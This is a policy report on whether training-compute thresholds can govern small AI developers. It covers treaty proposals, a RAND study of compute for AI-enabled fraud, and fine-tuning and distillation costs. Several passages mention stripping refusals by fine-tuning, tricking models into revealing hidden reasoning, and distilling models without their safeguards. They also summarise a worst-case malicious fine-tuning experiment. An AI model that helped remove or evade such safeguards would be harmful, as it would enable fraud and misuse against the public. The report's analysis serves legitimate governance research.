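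Scale may explain another part of the measured progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. Together, the innovations it tested reduced the compute needed to match the performance of a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP by a factor of about 8. According to Epoch AI, the reduction at 10^23 FLOP would be over 20,000-fold if the trend continued that far. If so, much of the progress came from using these designs in ever larger runs, which the treaty would stop.

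That somewhat helps the case for the treaty, since small runs may benefit less from new methods than the averages suggest. But the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do 10,000 times that in about three weeks, so the results may not apply to an office with 16 chips.

### The cost to ordinary computing and research

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues add that people could still use existing AI systems. Owners of larger clusters could keep their chips too, though some would have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

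This answers the objection fairly well for hobbyists, but less well for universities and small firms. Suppose a university team wants to train a language model with one billion parameters on two trillion tokens. By the formula in the first section, that takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $16,000. Under the draft, the team would have to submit its code, give officials access to its data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agency could make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, but a team studying how language models work might not get one.

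Barnett would also have governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, well before any treaty, and steer those buyers towards cloud services. This would keep the chips in a few large buildings that inspectors can find. It would also make small developers, including those who have done nothing wrong, depend on a few cloud companies.

Better technology could eventually make inspections less intrusive, but it isn't ready. Ansari reports an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He found that the mechanisms most useful for checking a treaty, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are the least mature. Until they exist, the treaty would rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network use.

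Critics also worry that a government could use chip registers and lists of researchers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues accept that risk, but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Readers who expect superintelligence within a few years may consider the inspections a minor burden by comparison, but those worried mainly about criminals with fine-tuned models have less reason to accept them, particularly as the treaty leaves most fine-tuning unrestricted.

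### Checking what researchers are doing

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but point out that governments have done it before. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private industry. The constitutionality of this remains unsettled, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine, *The Progressive*, before the Supreme Court could rule.

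Inspectors can look for the uranium or plutonium that nuclear weapons require, but the draft's commentary acknowledges that a better training method may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The proposed checks are interviews with researchers, records of where they work, auditors in high-risk organisations, and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve.

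These checks are more practical if only a few people can make important advances. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Governments could plausibly keep in touch with a group that size. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The restrictions would also have to cover the preparation of training data, which many more people can do.

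Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about 7-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A single unexpected advance of that size would cut the time 16 chips need for 10^24 FLOP from five years to less than nine months.

Imperfect research restrictions can still help. Most researchers want to publish and keep their jobs, so a legal ban would probably stop a lot of work even if inspectors missed some of it. If the ban slowed progress from 10-fold to 2-fold a year, the cluster limit would last more than three times as long. Barnett points out that the checks would be much less useful once AI systems can do the research themselves, because interviewing human researchers wouldn't reveal that work.

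### Countries that refuse

Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to apply to countries that never sign it. The coalition would refuse to sell them AI chips and could impose sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities they believed were being used for banned development.

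A country that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. The draft acknowledges the precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Either of the two leading members could also obstruct enforcement, because a surprise inspection would need approval from both.

Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He also expects leaders worried enough to stop their own AI companies to be willing to act against others. That is plausible when the target is a large foreign data centre, which satellites can see and which might threaten everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that American and Chinese leaders weren't yet worried enough to agree to a halt.

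Small clusters are a harder case. Inside a member country, the police can search an office that has too many chips. In a country that refuses to cooperate, foreign intelligence agencies may never notice the office, and few governments would risk a war over 20 chips. Smuggling makes such clusters more likely. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s had already reached China. A developer with 300 H100s in a country outside the treaty could pass 10^24 FLOP in just over three months.

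## The view that compute is the wrong measure for small developers

The two previous views disagree about where to set a compute limit, but both treat training compute as a usable sign of danger. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm and lists small models and hidden models among the developments that challenge it. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold fixed in law soon goes out of date.

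Sara Hooker ran the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops and sells language models, when she wrote the essay. Cohere drew on it in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the same month, and asked governments to consider other ways of choosing which models to examine. Cohere has a commercial interest, since a threshold that covered its models would add to its costs. Two of the small models Hooker uses as examples, Command R and Aya 23, are also Cohere's. But her evidence is public, so others can check it.

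### Small models that beat larger ones

Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion and came out seven months later. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes these gains to better data, new model designs, and techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or use tools.

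Parameters aren't the same as training compute, however. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the formula in the first section, that makes 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama-3 8B. Llama-3 8B therefore took about a fifth of the compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. That is still a large reduction in seven months. A small developer with 300 H100s would need over a year to match Falcon's training compute, but only about ten weeks to match Llama's.

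Hooker also objects that two models with the same FLOP count look equally risky, even if only one has had safety training, and that it is unclear what counts as one model. A developer could combine several models, each below the threshold, into a system that can do more than any of them alone.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently used the most training compute. Both views can be right, because a threshold may identify this year's leading models and still miss a small model that outperforms the leaders of two years ago.

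### Reasoning training and longer answers

In 2025, Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind raised a newer objection, that reasoning training can make a model much more capable with little additional training compute. Companies now give many models this training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and software rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI used it for o1 but not for the earlier GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original training compute, though it isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. Some of the gain came from letting o1 work on each question for longer.

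A small fraction of the compute for a large training run can still be more than a small developer has. The same article describes R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's initial training. The base model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A fifth of that is roughly 660 H100-months, which is a little over two months on 300 H100s or nearly seven years on eight.

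In practice it would take longer. In a separate analysis of spending on research and training, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at only 5–20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning. At 10% of peak speed instead of 40%, the 300 chips would need almost nine months.

Reinforcement learning has also become a much larger part of training since 2025. Cursor, which makes programming software, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it increased reinforcement learning 20-fold for its new model, and that the later training took more compute than the base model's initial training. Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) likewise attribute major recent gains to using more compute for reinforcement learning. In experiments reported in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for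 a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, so the percentages may not hold for commercial ones.

This partly answers the 2025 objection. If reasoning ability now takes a lot of training compute, a FLOP count that includes reinforcement learning will reflect that. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers had also complained that regulators overlook the models that score the answers of a model in training. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a language model called Thomson 1, shows that developers can count the compute those scoring models use. It reports compute by the EU's hardware method and includes the 32 extra chips that scored answers during each stage of reinforcement learning.

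Small developers don't have to pay for reasoning training if somebody publishes a model that has already had it. Even Cursor built its later Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Users can also improve a trained model's results by using more compute for inference. They can let the model reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, warns that this could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it.

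Suppose someone runs a 30-billion-parameter model 10,000 times on the same problem, generating 10,000 tokens each time. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP in total, or about four hours on one H100 at the speed assumed in this report's unit. None of it counts as training compute. Repeated attempts work best when wrong answers are easy to recognise, as they often are in hacking, where it is clear whether an attempt got into the system. The trade publication CyberScoop quoted Albert Ziegler, of the security company XBOW, as saying that cheaper models given more time can overtake the leading ones.

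But Ord expects the gains from extra inference compute to level off, so a model of GPT-4's standard might make little use of 100,000 times more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, but adds that models below a certain size may never become good at long, independent tasks. If so, someone with one gaming graphics card might wait a long time for a capable hacking assistant, however often they run the model.

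If lawmakers added inference compute to the count, then, as Ord points out, the total would depend on how each person uses the model, and a regulator would have to watch the users as well as the developer.

### What a harmful campaign needs

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to measure how much compute such users need. The paper covers models with under 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run on cheap hardware.

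Puri first collected results for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Each model's score was its average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he ranked the models that had passed a given score by size and recorded the size a quarter of the way up from the smallest, so that one unusual model wouldn't determine the result. The size needed for a score of 35% fell about 10-fold in a year.

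He then chose four real cases and estimated what it would take to repeat them with AI:

- **Email fraud.** In 2015, criminals impersonated employees of the technology company Ubiquiti and obtained more than $46 million. Puri simulated about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks.
- **Disinformation.** Around the Brexit referendum, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks.
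- **Fake nude images.** DeepNude, a 2019 program, made them from ordinary photographs. Puri simulated about 100,000 images in a month.
- **Voice fraud.** A caller imitates a relative's voice and asks for money. The software has to understand each reply and answer within a second or two.

Puri ran text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and measured how many operations each task took. He combined these measurements to simulate thousands of campaigns with different message lengths, image sizes and models. He multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work he had left out, such as researching the victims.

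Ten V100s were fast enough to cover the upper estimate for every campaign. According to Puri, they would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could cover much of the estimated range, and American export rules restricted neither.

### Why a lower threshold wouldn't separate them

Governments could lower compute limits until they covered these campaigns. Puri therefore estimated the compute needed for five ordinary jobs, and concluded that each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. If so, a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop the ordinary work too. This is his most important result for policy, but his figures support only a slightly weaker version of it.

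The table compares his estimates for the ordinary jobs with those for the two text campaigns. The campaign figures use his message count, message length and model size, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, without his tenfold margins.

| Job | Kind | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing eight hours of calls at a 20-seat call centre | Ordinary | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Checking a 1,000-person organisation's email for phishing for eight hours | Ordinary | 10^14 to 10^15 |
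| Writing 2,500 to 25,000 fraudulent emails | Harmful | 10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Writing 50,000 to 100,000 disinformation posts | Harmful | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognising objects during a four-hour drive | Ordinary | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | Ordinary | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | Ordinary | 10^18 to 10^19 |

The call centre and the email check have lower compute estimates than the disinformation campaign. Puri miscalculates the email check, multiplying 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens to get 800,000 tokens instead of ten million. Correcting the error raises the estimate to about 10^16 FLOP, which is still only about as much as the smallest disinformation campaign.

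The policy conclusion still holds, because it requires only that harmful and ordinary work overlap in how much compute they use. A limit low enough to catch the smallest disinformation campaign would be 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 could reach in about 25 seconds. That limit would also cover the protein research and the advertising system. Today's thresholds count only training compute, so they would miss all of these campaigns no matter how low they were set.

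### How far the RAND study goes

Compute thresholds are mainly meant for worse harms than these. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Ubiquiti fraud cost less than $50 million. Someone who supports California's threshold could accept all of Puri's figures and say that the police should handle fraud. Puri replies that the amount of compute doesn't always determine how much harm is done, and that designing a deadly pathogen might need very little compute. That is possible, but his simulations don't test it.

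The evidence that models are shrinking also comes from fairly weak ones. The highest average on the leaderboard was 52%, and the 10-fold fall in size was for models scoring 35%. Puri consulted the test suite in May 2025, so his comparison year probably ended around then, before the release of today's best open-weight models. Small models may have improved further since, but the study can't show whether they are catching up on harder tasks. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

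The campaigns use finished models, and the simulations include almost no training. Even for voice fraud, Puri left out the work of adapting a speech model to the voice of the victim's relative. His results therefore apply mostly to people who download and run models, and are weaker evidence of what a small developer could build.

Puri also did not show that models with under 30 billion parameters can carry out the campaigns successfully. He measured how much compute it takes to write 10,000 emails, but not whether anyone would believe them. The experiments he cites test separate steps of a campaign. In one, models with only 7 billion parameters wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of many larger models. In others, people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An email fraud also requires getting into company accounts, which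 Puri assumed the attackers had already done.

DeepNude is better evidence because it was a small model that people actually misused. Users downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies remained available after the original disappeared. No training-compute threshold in force or under serious discussion would have covered it.

### Testing what models can do

Critics of compute thresholds have proposed several replacements. A hypothetical case helps compare them. Three people run a 30-billion-parameter model on a gaming graphics card at home. They have adapted it to write fraudulent payment requests and have told nobody.

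One option is to regulate models by what they can do. Hooker would combine compute with other measures and with tests for particular dangers. Regulators would examine the top 5–10% of models each year, much as the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of median income rather than at a fixed sum. Among the 5,000 models in Puri's data, that would be 250 to 500. Small developers would no longer be exempt just because they used few chips.

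But the three fraudsters wouldn't submit their model, and nobody can rank a model they don't know about. A careless developer who publishes a model is easier to reach because anyone can download and test it, but by then other people can also download it.

Testing is more useful on the open-weight model that the fraudsters started from, if its maker tests it before publication. Few makers do this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's recommended testing approaches, and most met none.

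Testing also takes skilled staff, which many governments lack. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until agencies can evaluate models well, compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxy. It adds that if crossing the threshold only means registering a model, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. Heim and Koessler, who want a compute threshold to trigger such tests, think it is misguided to argue over which kind of threshold is better. That seems right for large developers, but the choice makes no difference for the fraudsters, because they would avoid both.

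### Regulating companies instead of models

Obligations could also depend on a company's size, as measured by its revenue. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) propose this in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, and say they want to spare such companies the cost of compliance.

They reasonably argue that it is hard to measure what a model cost to build, because one company may train a model, a second may improve it and a third may learn from its outputs. They estimate that the final training run for one of DeepSeek's smaller models cost under $1,000, while all the research behind it by DeepSeek and Meta might have cost close to $1 billion. Revenue is easier to establish, at least for a company with proper accounts.

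For small developers, however, a revenue threshold has the same gap as a compute threshold, and possibly a wider one. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, which would exempt almost every AI company. A careless research group with no sales would be exempt under any revenue threshold, and the three fraudsters would not report their income.

Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers also suggest regulating organisations, or the uses of AI where the risks are greatest, but they don't claim that compute measures have become pointless. Google DeepMind has a commercial interest, since its parent company trains some of the largest models and would have to comply with stricter thresholds. Rules on use can reach a small business, such as one that sells medical advice from an untested model. Fraud is already illegal, though, so a new rule on using AI for it would add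 little unless it helped the police find the people responsible.

### Defending the targets

Some measures work even if nobody finds the developer. Puri suggests using AI for defence, for example to detect cloned voices or repair software flaws before attackers use them. He also suggests what he calls social resilience, which includes teaching people about AI fraud, reporting incidents quickly and protecting the materials a dangerous plan would need.

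The Ubiquiti case shows how simple such a defence can be. If an employee has to telephone a colleague on a known number before sending a large payment, a well-written email isn't enough to get the money. The check works equally well whether the email came from a person, a large commercial model or a model running on the three fraudsters' gaming card, and it works even if the fraudsters keep their model secret.

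Puri also considers filters and hidden marks in AI-generated content, but these are weaker against small developers. A fraudulent phone script can look much like ordinary telemarketing, so a filter may miss it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can choose software that adds no marks.

Defence costs money, and the people who need it may not have enough. Surveys that Puri cites found that many organisations struggle to deal with AI threats because they lack staff or funds, or because no law requires them to act. A government could require banks to check unusual transfers, but a household that gets a call imitating a relative's voice would still have to recognise the fraud.

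Puri gives biology as an example of a field where defence may not keep up with attack, because a weapon may be easier to make and release than a vaccine is to produce and distribute. An attacker would still need a laboratory and materials, so governments could control those more tightly. Tighter controls might prevent an attack, but they wouldn't stop a small developer from building the model or giving it to someone who already has a laboratory.

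## Fine-tuning and distilling existing models on modest hardware

A small developer who wants a dangerous model will usually start from one that somebody else has trained. For the hacking example in the first section, with 70 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, the formula given there works out at:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

Eight H100s finish the job in about 3 hours and 40 minutes. At $1.80 per chip-hour, renting them costs about $53, though a few failed attempts could easily double that. Training the original model on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 150,000 times as much compute as this job and would take the same eight chips more than 60 years.

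Memory is often a tighter limit than compute. In ordinary training, the chips store each parameter, the latest correction to it and a running record of earlier corrections, about 16 bytes per parameter in total. Training a 70-billion-parameter model this way takes about 1,100 gigabytes, but eight H100s have only 640. Developers commonly reduce the memory needed by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small set of extra ones.

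The same technique lets people fine-tune smaller models at home. A gaming card a tenth as fast as an H100 could fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 100 million tokens in about a day and a half.

### Whether fine-tuning adds abilities

Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that a company trained into its model, which gives the user access to whatever abilities the model already had. It is less clear how much ability a few hours of training can add. If such training adds very little, a regulator can learn most of what it needs by testing the original model with its refusals removed, but if it adds a lot, an open-weight model that seems harmless in testing may become dangerous later.

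A short fine-tuning run can improve a model's performance. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and cost about $12 in computing. The model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. They think the model had already learned to reason from its original training data and that the 1,000 examples only activated the ability. Even if they are right, a test of the original model would have understated what users could get from it after half an hour of fine-tuning.

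*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes an experiment closer to the hacking case. OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, as dangerous as they could. They used reinforcement learning to train it on hacking challenges, and on biology tasks with access to the web. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

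OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. But it also had far more skill and computing power than a small developer, so the study is decent evidence that malicious fine-tuning doesn't turn a middling model into a leading one.

Fine-tuning also seems to have trouble teaching a model knowledge that was left out of its training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove texts about dangerous biology. The models resisted attempts to restore this knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. But by the usual formula, that much fine-tuning takes only about an hour on eight H100s, and a small developer could continue for weeks. The models could also use the missing information if someone included it in the prompt.

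On this evidence, fine-tuning with little compute mostly brings out abilities that the original training made possible. That supports the argument for regulating the companies that publish weights, because their models limit what small developers can make. The finding is less reassuring if the published model is already capable, because fine-tuning then has more to bring out. The strong open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 came out after all three studies, so none of the studies tested them.

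### How the laws count fine-tuning

Under the EU's test, a developer who modifies a model counts as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. Small developers can do a lot of fine-tuning without reaching that threshold. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 50,000 times the compute in the hacking example. A developer with 300 H100s would need about seven months to use that much, and one with eight would need more than 20 years.

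A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, that is a third of 10^23 FLOP, which 300 H100s reach in a little over three days. The person with eight chips and 100 million tokens would still use only about 1/800 of that amount.

Because the test is based on a fraction, the more compute a company used on the original model, the more a modifier can add before any duty applies. Yet larger models are probably more dangerous to modify. The rule makes more sense as a way of deciding who made most of the model, and so who should do the paperwork.

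California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward its compute threshold, which mainly affects companies that keep improving their own models. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, so someone who downloads a model already past it and fine-tunes that model for four hours on eight chips doesn't become a frontier developer.

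Casper and colleagues explain that California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, instead had a secondary threshold for further development of a model it already covered. They see the appeal of such a threshold, since a modest amount of extra work can substantially change what a capable model does, but they don't recommend for or against it.

### Copying a closed model through its answers

A developer who can't download a strong model (the teacher) may still be able to distil it by buying its answers and training a weaker model (the student) on them.

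*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes several ways to use a teacher model to train a student model. The teacher can write new training examples. It can also show the steps of its reasoning, which many companies now hide to prevent such copying, though users sometimes trick models into showing them. It can find errors and duplicates in the developer's existing data. Finally, it can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is most useful for tasks where a simple program can't tell whether an answer is right.

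Much distillation is normal practice. Google makes its faster Gemini models by distilling its larger ones, and academic researchers often train small models on the answers of commercial ones. The dispute in 2026 concerns companies that build competing products by distilling other companies' models without permission.

Anthropic published the most detailed account of suspected distillation in February 2026. It described three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, cited these figures in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). OpenAI and Google have reported similar distillation activity.

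None of the three companies appears to have responded publicly to Anthropic's account. The attribution is based on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it named.

*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported in July that Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew, and Moonshot didn't reply to a request for comment. By then, Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks.

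### What the copying costs

Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, which makes 32 billion in all. Training an existing 30-billion-parameter student on them takes:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about six chip-months of computing, which would cost roughly $7,500 to rent. It is 1/17 of the EU's lowest compute threshold and about 1/17,000 of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

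The exchanges may have been much longer than 2,000 tokens. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that they totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table shows how this changes the figures, and includes two smaller sets of training text that CNAS mentions. All the figures assume the same 30-billion-parameter student. The last column assumes the developer pays $15 per million tokens, a plausible price for a strong commercial model.

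| Training text | Tokens | Training compute | Time on eight H100s | Price of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign of 100,000 prompts that Google detected | 1 to 2.5 billion | 1.8 to 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 16 to 40 hours | $15,000 to $38,000 |
| As much text as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on example answers | 6.4 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 4 days | $96,000 |
| 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 32 billion | 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 weeks | $480,000 |
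| 16 million exchanges, by Lambert's estimate | 150 to 400 billion | 2.7 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 to 9 months | $2.3 to $6 million |

Even the largest of these training jobs stays below 10^23 FLOP. A developer with 300 H100s could do it in about a week.

At these prices, the answers cost more than 60 times as much as the training. A small group is therefore more likely to run out of money for questions than to run out of chips. It could spend less by asking fewer questions on a narrower subject, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with their 1,000 examples. Criminals might also avoid the cost by using stolen accounts.

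### Whether the teacher's compute should count

The student's low compute total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues think a developer who trained both models should count both. Otherwise, a company could use a lot of compute to train a teacher, distil it with much less, and report only the second step. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose direct costs DeepSeek put at under $6 million. That figure didn't include the cost of R1, from which V3 was partly distilled.

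They would exempt open models and data that a developer gets from others for free. It is often impossible to find out how much compute went into these, and anyone else can use them too. To stop developers from releasing their own work just to qualify for the exemption, regulators could still count anything a developer had itself published in the previous six months or so.

A closed teacher model owned by someone else falls between these cases. Casper and colleagues say that a developer who buys answers from an outside model should estimate the compute involved. They seem to mean the compute used to produce the answers, since the developer didn't pay for the teacher's original training.

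For example, suppose a group downloads a 30-billion-parameter student that its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens. The group then buys 32 billion tokens of answers from a closed teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token.

| Work | Compute | Does the group count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of the student | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | No, because it is a free, open model |
| Original training of the teacher | Unknown, possibly over 10^26 FLOP | Apparently not |
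| Producing the answers | 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP | Yes, as an estimate |
| Training the student on the answers | 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP | Yes |

The group's total is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU's lowest threshold. That is a fair measure of the group's own computing, but it gives almost no indication of how capable its model is. Including the teacher model's original training would better reflect the model's origins, but it would also put a homework project that used a few hundred answers from a frontier model above the Californian threshold.

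As a compromise, New York's original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The 2026 rewrite removed that clause, so New York now treats a distilled model like any other. The old clause wouldn't have covered small developers anyway. At $1.80 per chip-hour, $5 million would rent almost 3,900 chip-months, and the group in the table used six.

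Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate threshold for cost, partly because of distillation. A developer who buys answers from a closed model may not know how much compute was used to generate them, but has an invoice showing what they cost. The group in the table would pay about $480,000, which is a lot for a small group but very little compared with what a frontier company spends on a model.

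### How much the answers help

Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but doubts that distillation is the main reason they keep up. She thinks other factors matter at least as much, including original research by Chinese engineers. Distillation mainly supplies training data, so it can shorten or replace some stages of the work, but the developer still needs a base model, chips and people who know how to train models.

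CNAS puts more weight on distillation. It argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't make this effort if it didn't benefit them. It also cites Chinese researchers who have described the practice as common, and limited tests by Epoch AI in which distilled models did better on particular benchmarks.

The think tank admits that nobody outside the companies can properly measure how much the copied answers help. A researcher would have to train the same Chinese model with and without them, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because programming is easier to copy or because the companies chose to work on it.

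Johnson reports that Moonshot says Kimi K3 is still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If Kratsios's accusation is right, K3 is a copy that falls short of the original. But a small developer may not need to match the original. The three fraudsters in the previous section, for example, only need a model that writes convincing payment requests.

The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, warns that a distilled model can take on its teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because the distilled model learns from answers its developer chose to collect, and the developer can leave out refusals.

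The same property gives the teacher's owner some protection. If a closed model refuses to explain how to attack a water company's control system, a student model has no answers on the subject to learn from. Anyone distilling the model has to get past its safeguards, or settle for general programming skill and find the dangerous material elsewhere. Distillation is therefore probably a better way for a small group to acquire broad skills than forbidden ones.

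### Who can see the copying

The company that runs the teacher receives every question and knows which account asked it, how the customer paid, where the request came from and how the account behaves over time. Anthropic could describe the three campaigns because it had these records. A regulator relying on a compute threshold would have had nothing to examine, because the compute used to train the students on copied answers can fall far below the threshold.

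A single account may look ordinary. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, no more than many genuine customers make. Patterns across accounts are more revealing. For example, CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Several kinds of business between the copier and the teacher can hide these patterns:

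- **Cloud companies.** A customer can use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, for example. Amazon then sees the requests, and it promises not to share them with the model's maker.
- **Routing services.** Companies such as OpenRouter let software developers use many models through one account. They send requests under their own name and may spread them over several hosts, so no host sees the whole pattern.
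- **Unauthorised resellers.** These sell access in places where the model's owner doesn't offer it, and mix the copying with other customers' translation and programming requests. The leading reseller of Claude on Chinese shopping platforms has made over 50,000 sales.

Whoever runs the model still sees the questions in all these cases, but may not be able to link them to one another or to a person. American companies could share information about the questions they receive, but according to CNAS, a think tank, they hold back because they are unsure whether antitrust and privacy law allows it. CNAS wants the government to clarify this, and suggests that companies share coded fingerprints of suspicious requests without revealing the text.

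A small group copying a model would be harder to notice than the companies Anthropic named. At 2,000 tokens an exchange, 100 million tokens take 50,000 exchanges, about 1/320 of the number in Anthropic's disclosure. Over a month, that is around 1,700 a day, and a business using the model for customer service could easily send more. The model's developer would have to recognise the copying from the questions themselves, and questions about ordinary programming wouldn't stand out.

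Monitoring the teacher model no longer helps if its weights are open, because a group can run it on its own chips, ask it anything and train on the answers without any outside company seeing the questions. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1,400 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. It fits on three servers with eight H100s each, which some small developers can easily afford.

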